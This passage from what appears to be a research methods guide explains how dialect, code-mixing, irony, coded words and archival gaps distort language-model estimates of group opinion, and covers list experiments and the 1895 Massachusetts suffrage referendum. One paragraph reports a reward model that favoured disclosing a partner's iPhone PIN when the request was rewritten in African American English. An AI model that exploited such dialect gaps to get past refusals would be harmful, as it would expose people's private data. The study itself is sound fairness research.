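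Reweighting can also make the estimated level more accurate. In *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) searched posts by 31.5 million Twitter users from 2020 to 2022 for people who said they were out of work. The unweighted share followed the timing of official claims for unemployment benefit well but understated how sharply they rose and fell. Reweighting by age, gender and location brought it closer to the official levels. This is encouraging for poststratification, but people may be more willing to mention losing a job than to share an unpopular opinion.

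The best results for levels of opinion come from elections. Cerina and Duch combined language-model labels with MRP to estimate state results in the 2020 US presidential election, and report accuracy similar to the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight's. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used a newer model to infer the votes of 1,054 X users shortly before the 2024 election. Half of the search used political terms and the other half used trending topics, because people who post about politics are unlike the general public. After reweighting, the method predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC).

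However, elections are an unusually easy test. A forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45 of the 51. Cerina also gave the model each state's 2020 results, and the two studies could reweight people by their past votes. Deaf people have never held a vote on an interpreter law, so a researcher estimating their support would have no past result to start from or check the estimate against.

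## Reading dialect and mixed-language text

A researcher can correct a model's labels only by using the right error rates, and these can depend on how people write. Suppose 60% of the members of each of two groups support a reform. One group writes in standard English, while the other writes in a dialect or mixes two languages. The model's specificity is 0.90 for both groups, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the first and 0.70 for the second. The shares it labels as supporters are then

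first group: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 58%

second group: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 46%.

The researcher would report that most of the first group wants the reform and most of the second doesn't. The 12-point gap appears only because the model misclassified posts by supporters in the second group.

Much of the research on this problem concerns African American English, which many linguists call African American Language. It has its own consistent grammar, in which "he be driving" describes something he does regularly and "he at home" needs no "is". Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that not all African Americans speak it and not all of its speakers are African American. A study of posts in the dialect therefore doesn't represent African Americans in general, whose posts will also include other varieties of English.

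### Posts that filters remove

Language filters can discard dialect posts as foreign before a model processes them. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, gave a popular language-identification program two messages in African American English, and it classified both as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Filters for abusive posts can have a similar effect. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, cite studies in which such software scored tweets with features of African American English as more offensive than tweets without them. A researcher who removes "toxic" posts may therefore lose a larger share of posts in African American English, including the angriest objections.

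People who use several languages often choose between them by topic, so a filter that keeps only one language can remove much of what they say about some topics. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, hold two short conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The students rarely mixed languages within a message but often switched between messages. Spanish and the Creole made up 15% of messages about university life and 24% of those about food and culture, so keeping only English and Dutch messages would have lost more of the second conversation. People may choose languages differently in public than in a private chat with a machine, but an English-only sample could still mislead on subjects such as the reform of family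 or religious customs.

### Unfamiliar spellings and scarce examples

The program that divides text into tokens for a language model keeps common words whole. For example, "doing" may be a single token, while "doin" may be split into "do" and "in" (*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, 2025). The model then has to work out from context that the two pieces form a verb, which it can learn to do only from examples.

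African American English is scarce in the public text used to train language models. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of mainly English training text. Their software classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English in all but the baseline collection. That collection consisted of educational pages, and the share there was 0.0009%. They could not examine the private collections used to train leading commercial models.

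The shares are rough because the software often flagged text that wasn't in the dialect. Three native speakers checked a sample of the documents from one collection, C4, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of those the software had flagged. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The native speakers thought 51% of the texts that did contain such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. So a model learns about African American English partly from people and programs that caricature it.

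Developers' filters are one cause of the scarcity. C4 leaves out pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American English. The researchers also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

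One sign of the lack of examples is high perplexity, which means that a model predicts a text badly. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared 260 tweets in African American English with standard English versions. Average perplexity across ten models was 243 for the originals and 71 for the standard versions. It was 195 for versions in Nigerian Pidgin, but a language model wrote those, and machine-written text is often easier for other models to predict, so Pidgin written by people might score higher.

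Later training can add errors too. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer that people preferred and one that they did not. After the team used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, the reward models picked the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN away when the prompt left out the "is" and the possessive ending.

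Some of this drop may come from the artificial conversion. All 17 reward models scored standard English higher than the converted text. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored standard English higher, while nine scored African American English significantly higher and two showed no clear difference. Mire and colleagues had no human-written pairs suitable for repeating the accuracy test.

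### Dialect as a cue to opinion

Even when a model interprets a post correctly, the dialect may affect what it predicts about the writer. Abdullah and Orji tested this by placing their matched sentences in prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate and measuring the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives. On average, negative adjectives were more probable after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than after standard English. As a description of a prospective tenant, "corrupt" was 68% more probable after Pidgin.

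The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those from changing the speaker's favourite colour from red to blue, but they were consistent across models. All ten associated African American English with more negative adjectives when judging a roommate. The Pidgin results look more like confusion, because "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable. None of this measures stance, but a model that judges a speaker's character from dialect could plausibly judge their politics from it too.

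*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (October 2025) tested this directly with five models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that the models saw no labelled examples. The study used an existing collection of 20,914 tweets labelled as for or against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, and identified each tweet's dialect with software developed by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. The software classified only 339 tweets as African American English, so the study compared them with random samples of the other tweets, each of the same size and with the same proportion of favourable tweets.

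For each politician, the study calculated the share of supporters a model recognised among those writing in each dialect, then subtracted one share from the other. It did the same for opponents. For supporters, this is the difference in sensitivity, which was 0.20 in the two-group example. The average absolute differences ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. The study's abstract reports significant stereotypes, including an association between African American English and opposition to Trump. But its results section describes "very little bias" for dialect, and the association with opposition to Trump appeared mainly in FLAN.

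The results section fits the evidence better, but the test was too small to rule out a serious problem. If the 339 tweets were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would have about 57. With so few, even a model with no bias would show an average difference of about 0.04 or 0.05 by chance. The dialect labels are also doubtful. If the software labeled many standard English tweets as dialect, as it did with web pages in Deas and colleagues' study, any real difference would look smaller than it is.

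The same study found larger effects for text complexity, measured by sentence length and syllables per word. This matters for groups whose members have little schooling or write in a second language, as many Deaf signers do. The data were 4,901 posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and 1,603 tweets about Trump and Biden. The average difference between levels of complexity ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon. The largest single difference was on marijuana, where Mistral was about 40 percentage points worse at recognising opponents who wrote simply. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to label complex posts as opposed to gay rights.

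These results are suggestive at best. Only 626 of the posts were about marijuana, and most of those were in favour. If simple posts were as common among opponents as in the whole collection, the 40-point figure comes from about 20 posts. Different people wrote the simple and complex posts, and they made different arguments, so the simple ones may have been harder to interpret for reasons other than their simplicity. All five models are small or old by current standards. Llama failed to answer "favor" or "against" for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test, although the prompt allowed only those two answers.

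Comparing two versions of the same post avoids the problem of different arguments. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with 17,479 real tweets in African American English. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into the dialect. Six models, all larger than the open models in the stance study, labelled the sentiment of all three versions. Because translation can change a tweet's meaning, the paper focused on tweets whose original and back-translation received the same label and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets still received a different label in standard English.

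The two highest rates, 42% for a DeepSeek model and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B, are hard to interpret because both models often gave different labels even when both versions of a tweet were in dialect. For the other four models, between 13% and 21% of labels changed with dialect. The labels describe mood rather than stance, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in an estimate of a group's opinion. Still, the rates are too high to assume that a model reads both varieties equally well.

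### Mixing languages

Code-switching means moving between two or more languages within a text or conversation. An invented post about the interpreter law might read, "Me parece muy bien la ley, but who is going to pay for it?" The writer approves of the law in Spanish, then raises a worry about cost in English. A reader who understands only English would see the objection and miss the writer's support for the law.

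Few collections of mixed-language posts have stance labels. *An English-Hindi Code-Mixed Corpus* (2018) contains 3,545 tweets about the Indian government's withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016, and a program trained on them labelled 58.7% correctly. That program predates today's language models. More recent tests of language models mostly use sentences mixed by software and involve tasks other than stance detection.

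In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in standard English tests of reading, knowledge and inference with their Arabic, German, French or Chinese equivalents. Every model they tried did worse. Accuracy fell from 70% to 66% or 67% for Llama 70B, and from 59% to as little as 48% for the much smaller Llama 8B. Putting English nouns into text in other languages often improved accuracy. On Arabic text, Llama 70B rose from 61% to 66% and Mistral 7B from 35% to 48%. So a model might read Arabic speakers more accurately when they use some English words, and might underestimate support for a reform among those who write only in Arabic.

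Opponents of a reform often use irony, which makes satire a relevant test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) began with 13,873 sentences from Romanian news and satire sites. They used software to insert English, German, French or Italian words and phrases, and asked models whether each sentence was satirical or factual. People then checked 715 of the mixed sentences and kept 391. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two answers, for models given no training on the task. Guessing at random would score about 50.

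| Model | Romanian only | Mixed by software | Mixed by software, checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.0 | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 58.1 |

Mixing lowered the older Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points but the newer models' scores by only about 1 to 3. But on the sentences that people had checked, the newer models scored 5.5 to 9.9 points lower than on the full set of mixed sentences. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that Smădu and colleagues tried only on the checked sentences, scored 58.3, not far above guessing.

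Smădu and colleagues suggest that the newer models were partly reacting to patterns left by the software that mixed the sentences. This is plausible, since people rejected 45% of the mixed sentences they checked. But the 391 that remained are still artificial, and all are versions of just 50 original sentences, which may have been harder than average. A small drop in performance on software-mixed text is therefore weak evidence that a model can read what bilingual people write.

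Several models also labelled more factual sentences as satire when the sentences contained words from another language. For RoLlama, a model adapted to Romanian, the share rose from 51% to 83% when software replaced random words with foreign ones. If a model makes the same mistake with posts about a reform, it could mistake sincere support for mockery and count bilingual supporters as opponents.

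### Measuring errors for each variety

A researcher can look for such errors with **paired rewrites**. Group members who write in both varieties rewrite a few hundred real posts in the standard language, keeping each post's stance and tone. Other members confirm that each pair means the same, and the model labels both versions. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, the model labels 30 "for" only in the standard version and 10 "for" only in the original. Measured support would then be 10 percentage points lower in the original posts than in their rewrites, although both express the same opinions.

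A language model can cheaply translate dialect posts into the standard language, as in the 2026 audit of African American English, but people still need to check the translations. In that audit, three native speakers judged whether each of 2,000 tweets meant the same thing as its translation, and all three agreed on 91% of them. Starting from real dialect posts is better than converting standard English into dialect, which can produce sentences that nobody would write.

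Paired rewrites show whether dialect changes a label, but to judge which label is right, the researcher needs annotators from the group who know the dialect or both languages. Knowing the languages is not enough by itself. In *SemEval-2020 Task 9* (Patwa, Aguilar and colleagues, 2020), about 60 people who knew both Hindi and English labelled the sentiment of tweets that mixed the two, and the two people who read each tweet agreed only 55% of the time. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 327 studies of code-switching and concluded that good data for under-represented languages still depend heavily on experts and community involvement.

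Researchers can use the annotators' labels to calculate separate error rates for posts in the standard language, in dialect and in mixed language. The annotators should also identify the variety of each post, since the same person may use all three and software often misidentifies the variety.

Correcting every group with the same error rates can widen a false gap. In the example of the two groups, a test set with equal numbers of supporters from each would give an average sensitivity of 0.80. Correcting both groups with that figure turns 58% into 69% and 46% into 51%, which widens the gap from 12 points to 17. Correcting each group with its own sensitivity gives 60% for both.

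Estimating separate error rates requires many more hand-labelled posts. If annotators label posts by 100 supporters and 100 other people in each group, uncertainty about the error rates alone gives the corrected gap between the groups a margin of error of about 11 points. A researcher with so few labelled posts should not claim that the groups differ by 5 points.

Better models and instructions can reduce the errors, but their effects are hard to predict. When Mohamed and colleagues told models in the prompt that a text mixed languages, Qwen 72B improved by about 5 points or more, while Llama 70B got worse, by 17 points for Chinese. Training on mixed text was more reliable, and raised Gemma 4 31B's score on the human-checked satire from 61.8 to 72.6. The researcher needs to measure the error rates again after each change.

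Correcting the labels cannot recover posts that a filter has already discarded, so researchers should save the rejected posts and have bilingual members of the group read a random sample of them. If the filter rejected 1,000 of 10,000 collected posts as foreign-language, and 60 of a sample of 200 rejected posts are relevant and written by members of the group, the filter has removed about 300 posts that belong in the study.

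## Detecting dissent that is voiced indirectly

Annotators who know a group's languages and dialects can still misread a post if its intended meaning differs from its apparent one. Some members of an affected group who oppose a reform use irony, coded words or evasion, or say nothing, because they could lose friends, work or safety by opposing it openly. This makes the safer position to express look more popular than it is. These invented examples again concern the law that would require hospitals to provide sign language interpreters.

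| Form | Example | What a researcher may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | "Lovely, a stranger in the room while the doctor examines me. Just what we all asked for." | The author supports the law |
| Coded words | Members of a Deaf forum call the campaign "the choir", because moderators delete criticism of it | The post is about music |
| Outward compliance | A man signs the campaign's petition in front of his neighbours, then criticises the law to his brother | He supports the law |
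| Silence | A woman who posts about every other Deaf issue never mentions this one | She agrees, or has no opinion |

A better reader can recover the first two from the text. The man voiced his criticism only in a conversation the researcher can't see, and the woman has left nothing to read, so someone would have to ask them.

Misreading irony can reverse a result. If 1,000 people post about the law, 400 of them might support it and 600 oppose it, with half of the opponents writing ironic praise. A language model that reads all the ironic posts literally, but makes no other mistakes, will label 400 + 300 = 700 people as supporters. This puts estimated support at 70%, when true support is 40%.

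The usual correction for labelling errors works here only if the annotators recognise the irony. Suppose 400 posts support a reform and 600 oppose it, 300 of them ironically. A model that labels the ironic posts as support and all the others correctly has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, and it puts support at 70%. If the annotators recognise all the irony, the corrected share is (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / (1 + 0.50 − 1) = 40%, which is the true figure. If they notice only a third of the ironic posts, they count 400 opposing posts instead of 600 and measure the specificity as 0.75. The formula then gives 60%, which still wrongly shows majority support.

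### Public performance and private opinion

James Scott's *Domination and the arts of resistance* (1990) is about outward compliance. Scott, a political scientist, used "public transcript" to mean "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate" (quoted in *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, 2009). The hidden transcript is what subordinates say when the powerful cannot hear. A tenant might praise the landlord to his face and mock him at home. Scott therefore distrusted public deference as evidence that people accept their position.

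Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes a related problem that the economist calls preference falsification, which is publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure or fear. Unlike people with adaptive preferences, these people know what they want. Because they see only what others say in public, they may all overestimate support for the official view. A small event that encourages a few people to speak out can then encourage many more, and Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even their participants.

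In Scott's account, subordinates share their criticism with one another, so it should turn up in their jokes, songs and closed groups. Kuran's account allows that people may hide their views from friends as well. If they do, even a complete record of the group's private chats would be misleading, and only confidential answers from individuals would help.

Both accounts are open to the same objection. If a researcher interprets praise as performance, silence as fear and every complaint as the hidden transcript made public, no text can count as evidence that a group consents. The researcher can then attribute any opinion to the group, including the researcher's own.

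The solution is to say in advance what evidence would count against hidden dissent. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives four conditions that must all hold before someone misreports a view in a survey because it is sensitive. The respondent must have someone in mind, such as an interviewer, a spouse or the police. They must also think that this person or group could find out or guess their answer, would prefer a particular answer, and could harm them for giving a different one, for example through embarrassment, a fine or violence.

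Researchers can check each condition by asking members of the group what they think would happen to an open opponent. They can also test for hidden opposition to the interpreter law. If it exists, opposition should be more common in confidential answers than in public ones, most common among people who depend on the campaign's leaders for work or housing, and more visible after those leaders lose power. If a large enough study finds none of this, the consent is probably sincere. The same tests apply to hidden support, since supporters of an unpopular reform have just as much reason to keep quiet.

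### Coded words

Researchers have tested models more directly on coded language than on any other form of indirect dissent. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses. The title comes from a reviewer who wrote "Newspaper eat" in English. In Chinese, this is *bao chi*, which sounds like *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") spoken quickly. Chinese readers can work out a complaint that the restaurant's owner probably can't.

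Wan and colleagues labelled 7,744 reviews, of which 900 contained coded language, and asked five models to identify those 900. F1 scores ranged from 0.46 for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 0.78 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews, with a recall of 92%, but a third of the reviews it flagged contained no coded language.

False alarms would be a far worse problem in an ordinary collection, because coded language is rare there. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews that they had not selected for coded language, and only 19 (0.35%) contained any. If Gemini's scores come from all 7,744 reviews, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded ones. With the same error rates, in 10,000 ordinary reviews it would flag about 32 of the 35 coded reviews and about 600 uncoded ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

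In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect coded expressions better when given a taxonomy of the ways people disguise meaning. Its 11 classes include altered spellings, similar sounds, nicknames, emoji and ciphers. In one cipher, "161" stands for AFA, or Anti-Fascist Action, because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet. Two annotators labelled 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts and found coded expressions in 44.8% of them, a high share because the team had deliberately searched for likely codes. The team then had three models classify whether each post contained a coded expression, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt, and repeated the test on 800 of the Chinese reviews. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

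| Model | Posts, no taxonomy | Posts, with taxonomy | Chinese reviews, no taxonomy | Chinese reviews, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 62.9 |

Answering "no code" every time would have scored 55% on the posts and 51% on the reviews. The taxonomy helped all three models, but Sonnet gained only one point on the posts. Four older and narrower taxonomies helped less, and some made the models do worse than they did with no taxonomy. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded expressions, the new taxonomy raised the share it found from 48% to 62%, but the share of its marks that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. Stronger models released since then may find more.

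Finding a code does not reveal the author's stance. The most common code in the Chinese reviews, which appeared 102 times, replaces a grammatical particle with a similar-sounding character to seem cute. Of the two studies, Wan and colleagues' came closer to measuring opinion, by having models guess each review's star rating. Replacing the codes with their plain meanings reduced the error noticeably for three of the five models but made almost no difference for Gemini and DeepSeek.

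### Why cultural references are harder

A disguised spelling is easier to decipher than a cultural reference because most of the evidence is in the text. Anyone who knows the language can sound out the word or undo the substitution, and a model can learn the substitution pattern from other words. A cultural reference may contain no unusual words, and understanding it requires knowing the event, person or saying behind it.

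*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) gives the example of a Persian tweet that ends by asking "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they would prefer. The question is worded as an offer, but the rope is for hanging them. A model the researchers had trained on thousands of labelled tweets classified the tweet as not hateful.

The study covers hate speech rather than stance, but it shows how hard indirect language is to detect. Three native speakers labelled 10,000 tweets. Their agreement (kappa) on indirect hatred was 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language and 0.43 for cultural or historical references, mostly because they did not all recognise the same allusions. The two best-performing trained models scored an F1 of about 84 out of 100 on openly hateful tweets and below 10 on indirect ones, and references were the hardest kind. GPT-5 missed fewer of the indirect tweets but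 often mistook harmless metaphors for hatred. Recent models had similar trouble with mixed-language satire.

Some indirect references are easy to detect, however. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 found all 29 English posts that used a nickname for a known person, company or product, compared with 94% of posts with altered spellings and 76% of those with similar-sounding substitutes. Nicknames like these are widely used, so they probably appear often in training text, whereas an allusion to a quarrel within a small Deaf association would not.

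### Asking without learning anyone's answer

Better reading cannot recover opinions that people never write down. A list experiment is a way of asking about them that conceals each person's answer even from the interviewer. It has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a short list of harmless statements, then makes a longer version by adding the sensitive one.
2. Chance decides which respondents get which list.
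3. Respondents say how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.
4. The researcher subtracts the average count for the short list from the average for the long one.

Random assignment means that both halves should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average. If the half shown only those statements averages 2.1 and the half also shown the sensitive statement averages 2.5, the extra 0.4 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 40% of people agree with it.

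The protection fails for anyone who agrees with everything on the long list, because their total shows that they agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers therefore include one statement that nearly everyone accepts, one that few accept, and two that rarely go together. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people count it honestly.

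### Hidden views on female genital cutting

Ethiopia criminalized female genital cutting in a law that took effect in 2005. Supporting the practice there means dissenting from the law and from the campaigns against cutting. For *Measuring attitudes regarding female genital mutilation through a list experiment*, De Cao and Lutz (2015) surveyed 848 women and girls in Afar, a poor region where an earlier survey had found that about 92% of women had undergone cutting.

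Most respondents could not read, so each held a few stones behind her back, moved one to her other hand whenever she agreed with a statement, and then told the interviewer how many she had moved. One group of 400 women heard only harmless statements, which were about HIV and witchcraft, contraception, and couples deciding together how many children to have. Another group of 438 also heard the sensitive statement, "A girl should be circumcised". The first group agreed with 1.905 statements on average and the second with 2.297, and the difference gives an estimate of 39% support for cutting. When interviewers asked the women directly, 30% agreed with the sensitive statement.

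The gap of 9 points has a margin of error of almost 10, so it could be due to chance. Differences between subgroups are even less certain. When asked directly, 26% of women in areas with a sexual health programme said they supported cutting, compared with 38% elsewhere. In the list experiment, the figures were 38% and 40%. The programme may have changed what women were willing to say more than what they thought. But its organisers had not chosen the areas at random. In the version of the study published as *Sensitive survey questions*, De Cao and Lutz (2018) call it only suggestive evidence that women in the programme areas concealed more support.

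*Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* (Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues, 2018), a second Ethiopian study, found a clearer gap between direct and indirect answers. It surveyed 1,620 Arsi Oromo adults in the south of the country, nearly all of whom knew about the law. Gibson and colleagues criticised the Afar study for using interviewers from a sexual health charity, asking about cutting in the middle of a reproductive health survey, and measuring direct and indirect support on different scales. Their own interviewers were strangers of the respondent's sex, and each respondent answered either the direct or the indirect version. Support for cutting was 7.7% under direct questioning and 22.4% in the list experiment. Among women, whom the law is meant to protect, it was 7% under direct questioning and 27% in the list experiment.

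This study found no sign of hidden dissent among younger adults, whose support for cutting was 7% in direct answers and 8% in indirect ones, although the sample was small enough to miss a gap of 10 points. Among people aged 26 and over, support was 8% in direct answers and 30% in indirect ones. The gap was largest among older men with some schooling, about 3% of whom supported cutting openly and 45% privately. Gibson and colleagues note that such men hold positions of authority in the community, so an outsider who asked the village's leaders what people wanted would have been consulting the group most likely to conceal its view.

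In Mali, by contrast, men concealed opposition to cutting. For *What one thinks, what one says and what one does*, Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,200 men in the capital, Bamako. Mali has no law against cutting, and Muslim organisations have blocked attempts to pass one. In the list experiment, 54% of the men were in favour of cutting a daughter, and the figure was about 22 percentage points higher when they were asked directly. The difference between the two countries fits their laws and local pressures, though three surveys cannot prove that those are the cause. Researchers should therefore not assume in advance which opinion people are hiding.

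### How wrong a list experiment can be

List experiments protect privacy but are much less precise than direct questions, because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement and respondents' views on the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 respondents and evenly divided opinion, a typical list experiment has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±2 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance, but the estimate is still much less precise than one from a direct question.

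A direct question can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment, even when some people lie. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment is better only if concealment shifts the direct answers by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. Most affected groups are too small or too hard to reach for even 1,000 interviews.

Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that concealment usually changed the result by less than 10 points. The average difference was about 14 points for support for authoritarian governments, which researchers expected people to exaggerate, and indistinguishable from zero for attitudes towards gay and lesbian people. It is therefore reasonable to suspect hidden dissent where opponents risk prison, but not to assume that it explains every surprising poll.

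The method can also fail. *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2024) reports estimates from rural Ethiopia that were lower than the rates women reported when asked directly, and sometimes below zero, which is impossible for a true share. Some women may have given a low total to avoid association with the sensitive statement. Researchers should first test a list on a few dozen members of the group and ask them afterwards how they understood it.

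### Practical checks on posts

Even a successful list experiment estimates only the share of the group that dissents, so it cannot show which posts a model misread. Members of the group are again the best readers for finding those posts. Ideally, they differ in age, region and opinion, because they will then know different references. They should explain any allusion they rely on. If a reader suspects that an apparently sincere post is ironic but can't say what it alludes to, that suspicion is not evidence.

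Annotators also need to see the conversation around a post. "Just what we all asked for" could be sincere under an announcement of free interpreters and sarcastic under a news story about an interpreter who gossiped. The researcher can have annotators label a sample of posts twice, first without the earlier messages and replies and then with them. The more labels change, the more a model that sees only single posts is likely to miss. The model should then get the same context as the annotators.

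Researchers can test for outward compliance by comparing what people say in public and in private. With permission, they might compare posts under real names with posts in a closed or anonymous forum, preferably by the same people, since different people use different channels. Where that would be intrusive or dangerous, they can run a survey that randomly assigns group members to answer an interviewer or fill in a form alone. Higher opposition on the forms would support the idea that people are hiding their opposition, and equal opposition would count against that idea.

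Decoding indirect dissent can harm the people who voice it. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves, and a published glossary would help a censor as much as a researcher. Where opponents of a reform risk punishment, the report should not include the codes.

Finally, annotators and models need an "undetermined" label, separate from "no evidence", for posts that could be sincere or ironic. If annotators are confident that 30% of authors support the law and 35% oppose it, but cannot decide about the other 35%, support among the authors is between 30% and 65%. Dropping the undetermined cases would give an estimate of 46%, which assumes that supporters and opponents are equally hard to read.

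## Using archives when the group can no longer be asked

Researchers cannot run a list experiment with people who have died, and groups that lived before modern opinion polling began in the 1930s have no reference survey. For a group that faced a reform in 1860 or 1895, researchers have petitions, newspapers, letters, testimony and occasionally the result of a vote. People still make confident claims about what these groups wanted, for instance that most women did not want the vote, and many of these claims go further than the surviving evidence.

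### How a view gets into an archive

A view reaches a modern researcher only if the person who held it could write or find someone to write for them, an official or editor let the words through, and somebody kept the paper. In a digitised collection, software must also have transcribed the page correctly.

Illiteracy alone keeps most members of some groups out of written archives. In the 1870 census, five years after the end of slavery, about 80% of Black Americans aged 14 and over were illiterate. Several southern states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.

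Several of these losses affected the letters of Indian soldiers who fought in France in the First World War. Many of the men could not write, so they dictated to scribes. Historians know the letters mainly from extracts that British censors translated and copied into their reports. In David Omissi's collection *Indian Voices of the Great War* (1999), some soldiers who knew about the censorship wrote "black pepper" for Indian troops and "red pepper" for British troops.

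Editors also decide when to stop printing a debate. Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) describes an announcement in a local Massachusetts news column that no more opinion pieces on women's suffrage would be printed because a vote had decided the matter. A program that counted articles by month would record this as a sudden loss of interest.

The last losses come from optical character recognition, the software that turns a photographed page into text. The Utah Digital Newspapers archive holds an item credited to the Woman's Journal, a suffragist paper from Boston. The digitised text has "remon" where the writer almost certainly put "remonstrants", the usual word for women who opposed the vote, so a search for that word would miss it. Worn type and cheap paper cause more of these errors, so a poor group's newspaper is probably harder to search than a big-city daily.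 A researcher can measure the problem by reading a random sample of page images from each newspaper and counting the relevant articles the search missed.

### Whose stance each source records

| Source | Whose stance it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | People who saw it and agreed to sign | Those who refused and those nobody approached |
| The group's own newspaper | Its editors and contributors | Readers who disagreed, and people who could not read it |
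| Private letter | The writer, as expressed to one recipient | People who wrote no letters or whose families threw them away |
| Testimony | A witness answering somebody's questions | Whatever the witness thought it unwise to tell the questioner |
| Vote | Eligible people who turned out | Everyone who was barred or stayed at home |

One petition can express the stance of thousands of people, but a program that counts documents would give a petition with 5,000 signatures the same weight as a single letter. Signers endorse somebody else's wording, so their signatures are evidence of support for that particular request, not for everything the campaign wanted. Researchers can also look up the signers' names in a census to learn their age, occupation and birthplace, which is more than they could learn from most social media profiles.

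### The Massachusetts vote of 1895

Votes look like the best evidence of the five, and women once took part in a vote on their own suffrage. In November 1895 Massachusetts held an advisory referendum on the question, "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" Women there could already vote for school committees, and the legislature let anyone with that right vote in the referendum.

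| | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96.3% |
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 31.7% |
| Total | 109,174 | 187,837 | 36.8% |

The separate figures for women and men come from an unsigned account, hostile to suffrage, that Phelps (1910) reprinted in *Selected Articles on Woman Suffrage*. They add up exactly to the totals in Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures*, which suggests that neither the writer's bias nor a scanning error altered them. Simple arithmetic like this is an easy way to check digitised figures. In one scanned copy of the book, the majority against suffrage in the towns appears as "33^33^-", but subtracting the yes votes from the no votes gives 33,331.

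A researcher who took only the total from a database would put support at 37%, but men cast 92% of the votes.

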